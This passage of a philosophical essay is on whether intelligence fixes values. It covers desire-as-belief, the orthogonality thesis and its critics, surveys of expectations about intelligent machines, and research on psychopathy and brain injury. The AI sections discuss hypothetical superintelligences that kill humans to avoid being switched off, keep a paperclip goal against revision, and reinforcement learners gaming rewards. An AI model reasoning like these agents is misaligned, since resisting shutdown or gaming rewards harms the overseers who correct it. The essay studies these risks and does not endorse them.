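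Williams shows that a similar contradiction arises on two standard formulations of causal decision theory. Another formulation avoids it, but Williams thinks it gives terrible advice. In his example, a devil offers you one sweet if you refuse to play a game and two if you play. If you play, a coin is tossed many times, and you go to hell if every toss lands heads. On some leading theories of statements about what would happen, it is simply true that the tosses would not all land heads. The formulation then gives no weight to the possibility of hell and recommends playing for the extra sweet.

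*David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* also contains a stronger version of Lewis's result and two other ways to avoid it. Anti-Humeans could say that the proof applies only to impossibly idealised reasoners, or that decision theory cannot express their view. Neither reply depends on causal decision theory, so Williams's criticism does not apply to either. But both replies leave anti-Humeans without a mathematical account of how beliefs about goodness guide desire.

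In *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2016) deny invariance, the assumption that learning a claim is true doesn't change its value. Lewis was using Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which the value of a claim is usually understood as how welcome the news of its truth would be. Something you already know is not news, so it has a neutral value, which Jeffrey set at zero. Suppose that surviving the day is 100 units better than dying. If you think your chance of survival is 50%, the news that you will survive is worth 50. If you think it is 99%, the news is worth 1, and once you are certain, it is worth nothing. Bradley and Stefánsson add that objectivists can accept this change, because surviving is still 100 units better than dying and only the zero point of the scale has moved.

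This is a good objection to Lewis's proof, but it doesn't rescue the simple thesis. On Jeffrey's scale, everything you are certain of has the same neutral value. Suppose you know that one friend survived a crash and another died in it. If desire equals credence in goodness, you must be as confident that the death was good as that the survival was. Nobody's beliefs about goodness are like this, and it would be unreasonable to require them to be.

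According to Bradley and List, anti-Humeans can keep invariance if they treat credences about facts and credences about values as independent, so that learning a purely factual claim never changes anyone's evaluations. The colleague's remark about Meane mixes fact and value, so it would not count as purely factual. But people often treat facts as evidence about value. If a careful committee hires Meane, you may become more confident that the hire was a good idea. Bradley and List think anti-Humeans who allow for this should give up invariance, since it would be no surprise if learning that $A$ is true changed how someone evaluated it.

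### Degrees of goodness

Bradley and Stefánsson also have a simpler argument against the desire-as-belief thesis that does not need invariance. You are out sailing when your friends Ann and Bob fall overboard. Your credence that it would be good to save Ann is 0.95, and your credence for Bob is the same. You also think that saving both would be about twice as desirable as saving one. According to the thesis, your desire to save Ann equals your credence that saving her would be good, so it is also 0.95. Your desire to save both should then be about 1.9, which would have to equal your credence that saving both would be good, but no credence can be higher than 1.

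You could avoid this only if your credence that it would be good to save Ann were no more than 1/2, or no more than 1/6 with six friends in the water. The thesis goes wrong because it accounts only for how confident you are that something is good, not for *how* good it is.

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already proposed a thesis without this fault. On Broome's view, a rational person desires something to the degree that she expects good from it. If $G_i$ is the claim that the world is good to degree $i$, then

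$$V(A) = \sum_i i \times C(G_i \mid A)$$

Suppose you think that if the department hires Meane, there is a 1/4 chance of a result worth 8 and a 3/4 chance of one worth 4. Your desire for it to hire Meane should then be (1/4 × 8) + (3/4 × 4) = 5. In the sailing example, you can be almost certain that saving Ann would be worth 10 and that saving both would be worth 20.

Broome's thesis is consistent with decision theory. Bradley and Stefánsson show that it follows from Jeffrey's formula once we allow for claims $G_i$ about how good the world is. They point out that the thesis seems to imply invariance, which Jeffrey's theory rejects, and they avoid the conflict by letting each $G_i$ cover different possibilities as the person learns more.

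Williams thinks many anti-Humeans will want more than this, because Broome's thesis deals only with how good the whole world would be. People also seem to be moved by more limited beliefs, such as the belief that it would be good to give this money to charity.

Lewis's attack, together with the case of Ann and Bob, shows only that the strength of a rational desire cannot simply be confidence that its object is good, not that beliefs about goodness cannot motivate. Broome thinks that both sides should accept his formula, and that they disagree about whether people's desires ultimately determine how good each outcome is. Even if rationality requires people's desires to match their beliefs about what is good, Smith's kind of Humean could accept the requirement and add that people often fail to meet it. Bacon may have failed to meet it, if he believed that honest courts were worth far more than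 the money and still wanted the money more.

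## Whether greater intelligence would correct an agent's ultimate goals

Suppose instead that Bacon wanted money and rank above everything else and knew every relevant fact about the bribes. Greater intelligence would have helped him hide them. It would have made him honest only if there was something wrong with having those ultimate goals and he could have discovered this by thinking.

Hume thought that no ultimate goal could be contrary to reason. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described a man who seems to be a counterexample. The man cares about his future in the usual way, except that he "never cares about possible pains or pleasures on a future Tuesday". When he plans ahead, he prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. He has no belief about Tuesdays that explains this preference, and when Tuesday comes he minds the pain as much as anyone would.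 Parfit considered the preference irrational, although the man may be an excellent planner with no facts wrong.

### Agony on Tuesdays

The philosopher Sharon Street has argued that such a person is coherent. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post that criticises her argument, describes two ways Street fills in the story. In one, the man's preferences change at midnight, so on Tuesday he tries to cancel the agonising operation he booked on Monday. The conflict between his earlier and later selves makes the case hard to judge, because we may be objecting to how he treats his Tuesday self and not to his goal.

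In Street's other version, a man called Indy has the same attitude all week. On Tuesdays he feels detached from pain, like a Buddhist monk who stays calm on hot coals, so he does not suffer from it in the ordinary way. Indy is odd, but he no longer seems irrational.

The post replies that Indy may care about suffering as much as anyone and simply not suffer on Tuesdays. We could test this by offering him a choice between two sessions in a machine that controls his experiences. One would make him suffer intensely on a Tuesday while believing it was Wednesday, so that he could not detach himself. The other would make him suffer moderately on a Wednesday. If he chooses the Wednesday session, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, but if he chooses the Tuesday one, he seems as irrational as Parfit's man.

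This is a good objection to using Indy as a defence of Parfit's man, but it doesn't settle the dispute with Hume. To call the man irrational, we have to say that the day of the week is no reason to care less about a pain. Nearly everyone believes this, but it is a claim about what matters, and a follower of Hume can say that the man is merely very unusual in not accepting it. Parfit could answer that the man is failing to respond to an obvious reason, but neither side can point to an ordinary fact that the man has overlooked.

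Even if Parfit is right that it is irrational to prefer agony on a Tuesday to mild pain on any other day, a man with that preference would not necessarily lose it by becoming more intelligent. He might only become better at satisfying it.

### The orthogonality thesis

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) quotes Parfit's example and takes no side on whether the man is irrational. Bostrom needs only the claim that the man is not necessarily unintelligent, since he uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His orthogonality thesis is that, in principle, an agent could combine "more or less any level of intelligence" with "more or less any final goal". He pictures the two as axes at right angles because an agent's position on one does not determine its position on the other.

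A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom's examples include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and making as many paperclips as possible. The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. For instance, an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom's thesis separates intelligence only from the choice of ultimate goals, the last of the five steps between the facts and the action. Hume's separation comes earlier. On his account, a machine without feelings could know every fact about Nero's crime and still make no moral judgement about it. Bostrom's thesis is compatible with a machine that understands morality perfectly, answers every ethical question correctly and explains its answers better than any philosopher, but cares only about paperclips. Clarke could have accepted this, since he thought that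 people often see their duty clearly and refuse to do it.

Hume's theory of motivation would support the orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true without it. Even if some moral beliefs motivate by themselves, a machine's desire for paperclips might be strong enough to outweigh them. The machine might also be extremely intelligent without forming those beliefs, or so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

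In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong gives several arguments for a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis. He says the thesis is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence and others are so complicated that the agent would spend all its time working out what they were. His version excludes both kinds of goal.

One argument for the thesis starts from AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that collects as much reward as possible, whatever the reward is for. No computer could run AIXI, but we can imagine a being with similar powers and a strange goal trying to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal. Anyone who denies the thesis must say that this designer would fail, and that a human society would also fail, even after working on the problem for a million years. The argument is weaker than it sounds,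 because AIXI gets its rewards from outside, so Plato's Socrates could object to it just as he could to Legg and Hutter's formula.

Armstrong also points out that saints, serial killers and conceptual artists all have human-level intelligence but very different goals. People who could build a machine with that level of intelligence could presumably give it any of those goals. A man with a gun to his head will put all his skill into whatever the gunman demands, without becoming any less intelligent. A designer could build a single machine in which one part sets the goals, like the gunman, and another pursues them, like his victim.

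Armstrong's best argument involves an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. Anyone with an oracle could ask which plan would produce the most paperclips and carry it out. The person and the oracle together would pursue paperclips with superhuman intelligence. A critic who rejects this conclusion has to say that only agents with good goals can have great powers of prediction. That is hard to believe, because a doctor and a poisoner who want to know what a drug will do are asking the same question. A Platonist could still deny that the combined system was wise, but Bostrom never claimed that it would be.

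### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence. What they reject is a popular argument that uses it:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI could cause human extinction.

They think the first premise is plausible only if it is about general intelligence, which lets an agent step back from its task. An adult playing chess with a small child, for example, may realise that winning is not the point. But an agent that can step back can also question its goals, so they think the second premise is plausible only if it is about instrumental intelligence. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the conclusion does not follow.

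Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary superintelligent program that plays Go. People who worry about AI readily suppose the program would realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it would not also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that being able to consider a claim is different from concluding that it is true. More intelligent people, for example, are less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. The Go program could certainly consider whether killing everyone would be bad. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", the program will correctly conclude that it would not be bad. If "bad" means "reducing the balance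 of pleasure over suffering", the program may agree that killing everyone would be bad and carry on, because it does not care about pleasure or suffering.

Häggström also accepts that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal. But suppose a machine built to make paperclips wonders whether it should protect ecosystems instead. The only standard it has for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips. Changing its goal would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps the goal it has. One exception would be if a more powerful machine threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the first machine adopted the new goal, and promised to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it did.

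A machine could reflect on its goals, foresee that people might turn it off, and be very dangerous while still aiming only to make paperclips. This answers the charge that the argument needs two kinds of intelligence. It is less clear that Häggström has explained why reflection changes people's goals. He suggests that our goals may be flexible because we are confused about what we want. But Müller and Cannon describe a person who was brought up to count grains of sand and gives it up after thinking about it, and that person does not seem confused.

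The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the paperclip machine could not do the same. Häggström replied that if it did, its final goal must have been something else all along, such as making paperclips until it found a worthier goal. On this reply, no example could count against the thesis, because any goal an agent gave up after reflection would not have been final. Häggström concedes that the reply is somewhat circular, since it assumes that agents can have such stable final goals.

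### What would make a superintelligence moral

According to Häggström, a superintelligent machine would have to be moral if three claims were all true:

- **Realism:** there is an objectively true morality.
- **Knowability:** any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is.
- **Internalism:** any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows what it is will act on it.

Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it holds, but does not rule it out. Even if it does hold, the result could be bad for humans. If the true morality required maximizing pleasure, a moral machine might replace us with something that could feel more of it.

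Dung replies that internalism only restricts what we should call a sincere moral judgement, and does not predict what an intelligent machine will do. If a machine said "killing is wrong" and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalism would imply only that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

The reply correctly describes what many philosophers mean by internalism, but it does not show that the argument is invalid. Knowing that killing is wrong presumably involves sincerely judging that it is. If Dung's machine makes no such judgement, it does not know that killing is wrong, however intelligent it is. So Dung has actually challenged the assumption that enough intelligence guarantees moral knowledge.

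A defender of that assumption should ask what the machine has failed to learn. If it can answer every moral question correctly and explain why, perhaps it has learned everything, and we deny this only because of our rule for using the word "judgement". In that case, Dung is right that internalism offers no protection. But Plato and Price thought that someone who was unmoved by the good had failed to see it. On their view, the machine is missing a truth that a better mind might find. Dung shows that this view needs more support than a rule about what to call a judgement, but he does not refute it.

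Häggström's version of internalism is also unusually strong, because most internalists allow other desires to outweigh the moral motive. On their view, a superintelligence might feel a slight reluctance to kill and kill anyway, as Hume thought Nero did.

### Learning facts and learning values

In a 2020 paper that Dung quotes, Peter Railton suggests that the abilities to respond properly to evidence and to ethical considerations may have a common root. If so, a highly intelligent system could not easily lose its ability to respond properly to ethical considerations without serious damage to its general problem-solving. Railton's objection does not rely on internalism, and part of his evidence for it is that psychopaths have cognitive deficits.

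Intelligence and moral understanding might draw on some of the same learning. A child learning to predict what other people will do has to learn what hurts them, what they consider fair and when they feel betrayed. She also needs to know these things to treat them well.

Dung answers that the orthogonality thesis is about goals, not moral reasoning. A superintelligence might be the best moral reasoner and still have no motive to do what it concludes it ought to do. This answers the objection if "responding" to ethical considerations means recognising them, since a con artist can recognise them without acting on them. But Railton may mean that a system learns to give them weight in its decisions. The same learning would then shape its goals as well as its understanding, and Dung's distinction would not answer the objection.

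Dung says that critics of the thesis need to show that an agent must have particular goals to have, or to learn, certain abilities. He doubts that they can, because of how engineers train many AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to collect more of a numerical reward. Engineers can choose almost any reward, and the system can become excellent at obtaining it. Some game-playing systems, for example, have learned to go in circles collecting points instead of playing the game as their designers intended. However, Dung leaves open whether engineers could train a system to solve a wide range of real-world problems using just any reward.

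Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that intelligence of this broader kind depends on values. Living things evolved knowledge and values together because both helped them survive. An animal looks for dangers and opportunities from the start and ignores most of the rest, rather than recording its surroundings neutrally and then deciding what is important.

Heylighen thinks that any intelligence in the real world needs values to pick out what is relevant, because it could never examine every possibility. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns faces roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> possible sequences. A 500-word reply drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10<sup>2000</sup> forms. The frame problem is researchers' name for the difficulty of ignoring what does not matter. On this view, a machine that evaluated everything by its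 effect on paperclips would never finish evaluating its options.

According to Heylighen, language models avoid the problem because they learn from human writing which continuations are plausible, and they pick up the writers' values along with their knowledge. A model asked to design a paperclip factory would not suggest human flesh as a raw material.

Chess is a poor example for Heylighen's purposes. Chess programs aim only to win, and they easily beat the best human players without examining every sequence of moves, because they use shortcuts to recognise promising positions. Heylighen objects that such shortcuts usually work in only one domain, but a more general agent might learn many of them and use them all to make paperclips.

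The argument from evolution also does not show that intelligent agents will have *good* values. A leopard's values shape what it sees by directing its attention to antelopes. Intelligence may require values of some kind without requiring moral ones, as with Putnam's point about simplicity in science.

Heylighen's argument about language models is stronger, because most of the people whose writing the models learn from think murder is wrong. But a model that can continue a story in the role of a decent character can probably also continue it in the role of a murderer. And as Dung notes, developers then train commercial models with rewards, so the models' values may differ from those they picked up from the text.

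### Possible, likely and the default

People who argue about superintelligence often confuse three claims about an agent with great intelligence and terrible goals: that it is possible, that it is likely, and that it is the default, meaning what we would get unless somebody took care to prevent it. An outcome can be the default without being likely. Milk goes sour by default in a warm kitchen, but most of the milk people drink is fresh because they keep it in the fridge.

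Bostrom claims only that such an agent is possible, and he adds that it might not be easy in practice to give a superintelligence whatever goal we chose. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes the claim that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible from the claim that high intelligence is almost equally likely to come with any goals. According to the post, Armstrong's wording suggests the second claim, but he argues only against the extreme view that every superintelligence designed by humans must end up with one of a few goals. This criticism is fair, because showing that an oracle could help someone make paperclips does not show how many people would want to use it that way.

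Railton and Bostrom could therefore both be right. If learning about the world usually leads an agent to good values, a superintelligence with terrible goals might be possible but rare. Dung accepts that this would undermine the argument that superintelligence is dangerous, even though it is consistent with the thesis.

The goals a machine has by default depend on how people build it. Bostrom thought in 2012 that it would be easier to create a machine with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with human-like values. That still seems reasonable if engineers train a machine from scratch with a crude reward, but it is much less clear if the machine first learns from human writing.

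The likelihood of a bad outcome also depends on how careful developers are and how well their precautions work. Dung concludes that the risk of catastrophe is significant if superintelligence is probable and giving it harmless goals is very difficult, and describes both as strong assumptions. Häggström's personal estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years is around 10%, a figure that can't be derived from the orthogonality thesis.

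### What people expect of an intelligent machine

Most people have never heard of the orthogonality thesis, but they may still have expectations about how intelligence relates to morality. Myers and Everett examined these expectations in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, which reports nine preregistered studies with about 3,900 participants. In the five main studies, people in the UK read about either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom.

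In one of these studies, 362 people read that either Tom or OmegaAI had very low intelligence, and rated the agent on several scales from 1 to 7. They then read that a breakthrough had made the same agent superintelligent, and rated it again. Myers and Everett told participants that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent was working towards, which is close to Bostrom's definition. The researchers measured two aspects of morality. *Moral competence* covered knowing moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, and explaining why an action was right or wrong. *Moral motivation* covered concern to avoid harm, to help others and to be fair.

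Ratings of moral competence rose by about 2.4 points, with no significant difference between Tom and OmegaAI. Ratings of moral motivation also rose, but trust rose only for OmegaAI. The table gives the average changes in standard deviations, a measure of how much the ratings vary.

| Rating after the increase in intelligence | OmegaAI | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Moral motivation | +1.07 | +0.56 |
| Trustworthiness | +1.05 | +0.12 (not significant) |
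| Danger | −0.17 | +0.29 |

The result for danger is not reliable. In the last study, Myers and Everett asked 365 people directly how the breakthrough would change the agent. Participants again expected more moral motivation, by 0.92 standard deviations for OmegaAI and 0.89 for Tom, but this time they expected both to become *more* dangerous. These expectations may be consistent, since a more powerful agent can do more damage even if it means well.

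Myers and Everett describe their participants as resisting orthogonality. This is true only if orthogonality means that an agent's intelligence is no evidence of its likely goals. The participants said what they expected of one agent, and a person can expect an intelligent machine to be kind while accepting that an intelligent machine could be cruel.

The design may also exaggerate the effect on motivation. An agent with very low intelligence might not realise it was hurting anyone, so people might hesitate to call it "concerned with avoiding harm". When it became intelligent, they may have raised their ratings partly because it could now understand what harm was.

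Still, the participants expected a machine that was better at achieving its goals to have kinder goals, and in the last study, those who expected a larger increase in moral motivation also expected a larger increase in trustworthiness. Myers and Everett note that more capable AI models currently tend to agree more closely with human moral judgements, but they attribute this largely to developers' safety training. If they are right, someone who trusts a machine because it is intelligent could be correct about most machines in use today but badly wrong about one whose developers had skipped that training.

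## Psychopathy, brain injury and autism as tests of separability

If intelligence and moral understanding are separate capacities, an illness or injury might damage one and leave the other intact. Hume would expect someone who still reasoned well but could no longer feel approval or blame to find nothing wrong with a murder. Plato's Socrates would expect every wrongdoer to be ignorant of something, so a person who did terrible things with full knowledge of right and wrong would refute him, though not Clarke.

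Psychopathy looks like an obvious test of these predictions. It is a cluster of personality traits, including callousness, deceitfulness, impulsiveness and lack of remorse. Clinicians who assess prisoners usually use the Hare Psychopathy Checklist, which has 20 items worth up to 2 points each. Many call anyone who scores above 25 or 30 a psychopath. The traits come in degrees, so any threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

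### Hitting people and talking in class

Children as young as three think that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that pulling someone's hair is wrong even if the teacher allows it. Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, explains that psychologists use questions about such cases to test whether people can tell moral rules from conventional ones, which depend on authority.

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave this task to twenty men in British high-security hospitals, ten of them psychopaths. He expected the psychopaths to say that hitting, like talking in class, would be acceptable if a teacher permitted it. Instead they tended to say that nothing on the list was acceptable, even with the teacher's permission. They were also less likely than the other men to mention the victim's suffering when they explained why an act was wrong.

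Blair's explanation is close to Hume's theory. Most children find it unpleasant to see someone in distress, so they learn that hurting people is bad in a way that talking in class is not. A child who lacked this response could still learn which acts adults forbid, but would see no difference in kind between them. This does not explain why the men called every rule moral rather than conventional. Blair suggested that they wanted to show how well they had learned the rules, perhaps because they hoped for release. If so, their answers may reflect that motive more than their understanding.

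In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) used a test in which prisoners could not look good by condemning everything. They told 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy that people had already rated half of the listed acts as wrong even if no rule or law forbade them, and asked the prisoners to pick out which ones. A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did, but some components of psychopathy did, and so did IQ.

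This much larger study was a better test of whether psychopaths can draw the distinction, but it also changed the question, so that a prisoner could get every answer right by knowing what other people consider wrong. R. M. Hare thought that this is all amoralists know. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study in which researchers asked some American online workers whether they personally found an action acceptable, and others whether society would. The results suggest that people with high psychopathy scores differ from others both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's.

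The effect of IQ is some evidence that moral understanding draws on general intelligence. But intelligent people do better on most written tests, whatever the subject.

### Knowing and not caring

In 2010, Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser drew the bolder conclusion that psychopaths know what is right but do not care. They gave 21 dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders and 23 other offenders at a Dutch forensic clinic, and to 35 healthy men. In one dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you flip a switch that diverts it towards one person. In another, you can stop the trolley only by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. All three groups were more willing to cause harm from a distance, as with the switch, than in person, and their answers did not differ significantly. Nor did the groups differ significantly on a questionnaire about the importance of keeping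 promises, not stealing and so on.

This looks like the wrongdoer whom Plato thought impossible, but the evidence does not firmly support that conclusion. In 4 of the 11 dilemmas where harming someone in person would benefit others, the psychopathic men said yes 20 to 40 percentage points more often than the other groups. With only 14 such men, the gap may be due to chance or may be a real difference that the study was too small to confirm. The researchers also asked participants what they would do, not what was right. The two answers can differ, as the title of another study, *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, indicates. The men were also not brilliant reasoners like Nora, the imaginary adviser on medical ethics who is unmoved by her own advice. IQ scores were available for only 7 of the 14, and averaged 82.

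Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined the results of 27 samples totaling 4,376 people. Some of the studies used dilemmas, and others used measures based on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment and serving one's own interests, through deferring to authority, to universal principles such as human rights. These measures assess people's reasons as well as their verdicts.

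| Measure | Correlation with psychopathy |
|---|---|
| All moral deficits together | .14 |
| Dilemmas | .16 |
| Kohlberg's kind of moral reasoning | .10 (not significant) |
| Published studies only | .18 |
| Unpublished studies only | .03 (not significant) |

A correlation of .14 is small. If you picked two people at random, the one with the higher psychopathy score would have the less typical moral judgement about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no connection. The true correlation may be even smaller, because the effect almost disappears in the unpublished studies.

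It is also doubtful that the dilemmas measure a deficit. Marshall and colleagues counted it as atypical to sacrifice one person to save several, but Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, would have been atypical by this standard too. The Kohlberg measures come closer to moral understanding in Hills's sense. On one of them, across five samples, people with more psychopathic traits gave somewhat less weight to universal principles, with a correlation of −.22.

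Cardinale and Marsh, in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, give some further support to Plato's view that people do wrong out of ignorance. They argue that standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which a person can apply without feeling anything. In their study, people with more psychopathic traits judged physical harm much as others did, but their judgements about frightening people were abnormal. Someone who does not grasp what is bad about frightening people is ignorant of something morally important. Still, this would not explain most of what violent offenders do, since they presumably know that stabbing someone is wrong.

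### Whether psychopaths lack feeling

If psychopaths have little feeling but make nearly normal moral judgements, that is a problem for Hume's view that moral judgement depends on feeling. But the evidence that they have little feeling is surprisingly poor. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* summarises a 2025 review by Larsen and colleagues of 66 empathy studies, with 5,711 participants assessed with Hare's psychopathy checklist. The studies reported 1,672 effects, 89% of which were not statistically significant.

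Counting non-significant results is a crude method, because small studies often miss real effects. Of the 1,672 results, 182 were significant, compared with about 84 expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold if there were no effects. Larsen and colleagues attribute the significant results mainly to flexible analysis, in which researchers try several methods and report the one that gives a significant result. A pooled estimate is more informative. *Comparing the relationship between emotional responsiveness and psychopathy across assessment types* combined eight studies, mostly of male offenders, and found a correlation of −.01 between psychopathy and emotional responsiveness. The margin of error was −.11 to .09, so a large deficit is unlikely.

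These results weaken the case against Hume because, on his theory, people with normal feelings should make normal judgements. They also make it harder to say that psychopaths know right from wrong but do not care. But caring involves more than empathy, since someone can wince at another person's pain and still value their own profit more. *Social economic decision-making and psychopathy*, a series of meta-analyses, found that people with more psychopathic traits cooperate less, even though their moral judgements are nearly normal.

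Psychopaths are, on average, about as intelligent as other people, although Hervey Cleckley, the American psychiatrist whose book *The Mask of Sanity* (1941) shaped the modern idea of the psychopath, listed "good intelligence" among their traits. *Untangling Intelligence, Psychopathy, Antisocial Personality Disorder, and Conduct Problems* (Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues, 2019) found a correlation of −.07 between psychopathy and intelligence. This predicts that a person one standard deviation higher in psychopathy will score about one IQ point lower. Emotional traits such as callousness went with slightly lower intelligence, and interpersonal traits such as charm and manipulativeness with slightly higher.

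Peter Railton cited psychopaths' cognitive deficits as evidence that learning facts and learning values have a common root. However, their deficit in general intelligence is too small to give this claim much support. High intelligence does little to prevent callousness, and callous people are not especially intelligent.

### Brain injury in adults

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex is the lower middle part of the front of the brain. People who suffer damage to it as adults usually keep their language, memory and general intelligence. But according to *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation*, they often become self-centred and tactless, make bad decisions, and feel little emotion apart from outbursts of frustration.

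The neurologists Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio studied one such patient, EVR, in 1991. He had been a successful accountant until surgeons removed a tumour from this part of his brain when he was 35. Within a few years he had lost his savings in a reckless business venture and divorced twice. Yet his IQ was well above average. When Saver and Damasio described social problems to him, he thought of sensible solutions and foresaw their consequences, and he reasoned about moral dilemmas at an advanced level on Kohlberg's scale.

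EVR knew how people ought to behave but could not run his own life, which seems to count against Socrates' view that anyone who knows what is good will do it. But most of his decisions harmed himself, so he resembles someone who lacks Aristotle's practical wisdom more than a villain. Aristotle would also distinguish reasoning well about a described case from seeing what to do without a description. EVR only had to do the first in the laboratory, because Saver and Damasio had already picked out what was relevant.

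*Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) found that six patients with prefrontal damage made unusual moral judgements only where a terrible act would save several lives. They agreed with everyone else that it would be wrong to kill a baby because you did not want to look after it. But they were more willing than other people to smother a crying baby to stop soldiers from finding and killing a whole group in hiding.

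Physical measurements support the idea that feeling makes the difference here. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* reports that healthy people who sweat more when they consider such dilemmas are less likely to approve of the harm, and that patients approve of it without this reaction. But Hume's theory predicts that a person without moral feelings would not condemn *any* killing, and these patients condemned most killings.

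The patients are not simply unemotional. In the ultimatum game, one player offers another a share of some money, and if the second player refuses, neither gets anything. *The role of social cognition in decision making* notes that patients with this injury reject unfair offers more often than other people do. If they had merely lost their feelings, they should have accepted these offers, since rejecting them costs money.

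A more serious defect is that the patients tend to judge actions mainly by their results rather than by the intentions behind them, so a failed attempt at murder seems less bad to them than it does to others. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of studies of brain damage, suggests that they have trouble considering anything beyond what they are currently experiencing, including other people's intentions. If so, their moral problem is partly a problem with imagination, which factual thinking also needs.

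### Brain injury in infancy

A follower of Hume can argue that adult patients still condemn most killings because they had decades of normal feeling before their injury and may now rely on beliefs they formed then. If so, someone who suffers the same injury before learning any morality should have much worse moral judgment.

In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two such people. One was a woman of 20 who had been run over by a car when she was 15 months old. The other was a man of 23 who had had a brain tumour removed when he was three months old. Both had grown up in stable homes and had normal general intelligence, but they lied, stole, neglected their own children and showed little remorse. Unlike EVR, they also did badly on the moral reasoning test, where they reasoned about dilemmas largely in terms of avoiding punishment.

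*The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* cites two further studies with a similar pattern, in which earlier damage had milder effects on other cognitive abilities but more severe effects on social and moral reasoning. The more severe effects make sense, despite a young brain's ability to recover, if this region helps people *learn* morality and they can keep much of what they learned without it. Similarly, someone who goes deaf at 35 can still speak because they have already learned to by listening, which a child born deaf cannot do.

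The early cases are the best clinical evidence for Hume, but they do not settle his central claim. Even if a person needs feelings to learn that cruelty is wrong, its wrongness may not consist in anyone's feelings. Similarly, we learn the shapes of most things by sight, but shapes are not made of visual experiences. Price could say that emotion directs a child's attention to moral truths that the understanding then grasps.

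The two patients' deficit may not have been specifically moral either. *The neurobiology of moral sense* reports that injuries before the age of 16 can also leave people insensitive to the future consequences of their decisions and unresponsive to repeated attempts to correct their behaviour. A child who does not learn from punishment may grow up both dishonest and imprudent. IQ tests would not detect this problem, but it would be a serious defect in intelligence as Legg and Hutter define it, the ability to collect reward in many environments. So the patients show that moral understanding can fail when IQ is normal, but they may not show that it can fail when intelligence is normal in every sense.

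### Autism and the wish to do right

Autistic people often find it hard to tell what others are thinking or feeling from their faces and tone of voice, but many are highly conscientious. The philosopher Jeanette Kennett argued in 2002 that this is a problem for Hume:

1. Psychopaths and autistic people both have reduced empathy.
2. Many autistic people nevertheless care a great deal about doing what is right, and work out what that is by looking for reasons and consistent principles.
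3. So reduced empathy cannot be what prevents psychopaths from being moral.
4. What moral people need is a concern to act for good reasons, as Kant thought.

The usual reply is that "empathy" in this argument can mean either working out what somebody feels or being concerned about it. An autistic man may not notice that his colleague has been crying, but be very upset when someone tells him and stay late to do her work. He has trouble with the first step of what Hume called sympathy, reading the signs of another person's emotion. Once he knows what she feels, it affects him as it would anyone else. A con artist, by contrast, reads people well but does not care how they feel.

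Blair's work fits this reply. In 1996 he found that autistic children, including those who had difficulty understanding what other people believe, could tell moral rules from conventional ones. Other people's distress apparently still mattered to them.

Some autistic people do report weaker emotional responses. Many of them also have alexithymia, a difficulty in recognising one's own feelings that is also common in people who are not autistic. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* links this trait to a greater willingness to sacrifice one person for several. So a study comparing autistic people with others might attribute the effects of alexithymia to autism if it did not measure the trait.

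The reply greatly weakens Kennett's first premise, but part of her argument survives. If someone with weak sympathy is honest because he cares about being fair, then sympathy is not the only source of morality. Hume could call this concern for fairness a calm passion. That would preserve the claim that morality requires some feeling, but not Hume's account of which feeling it is.

### Looking for morality in the brain

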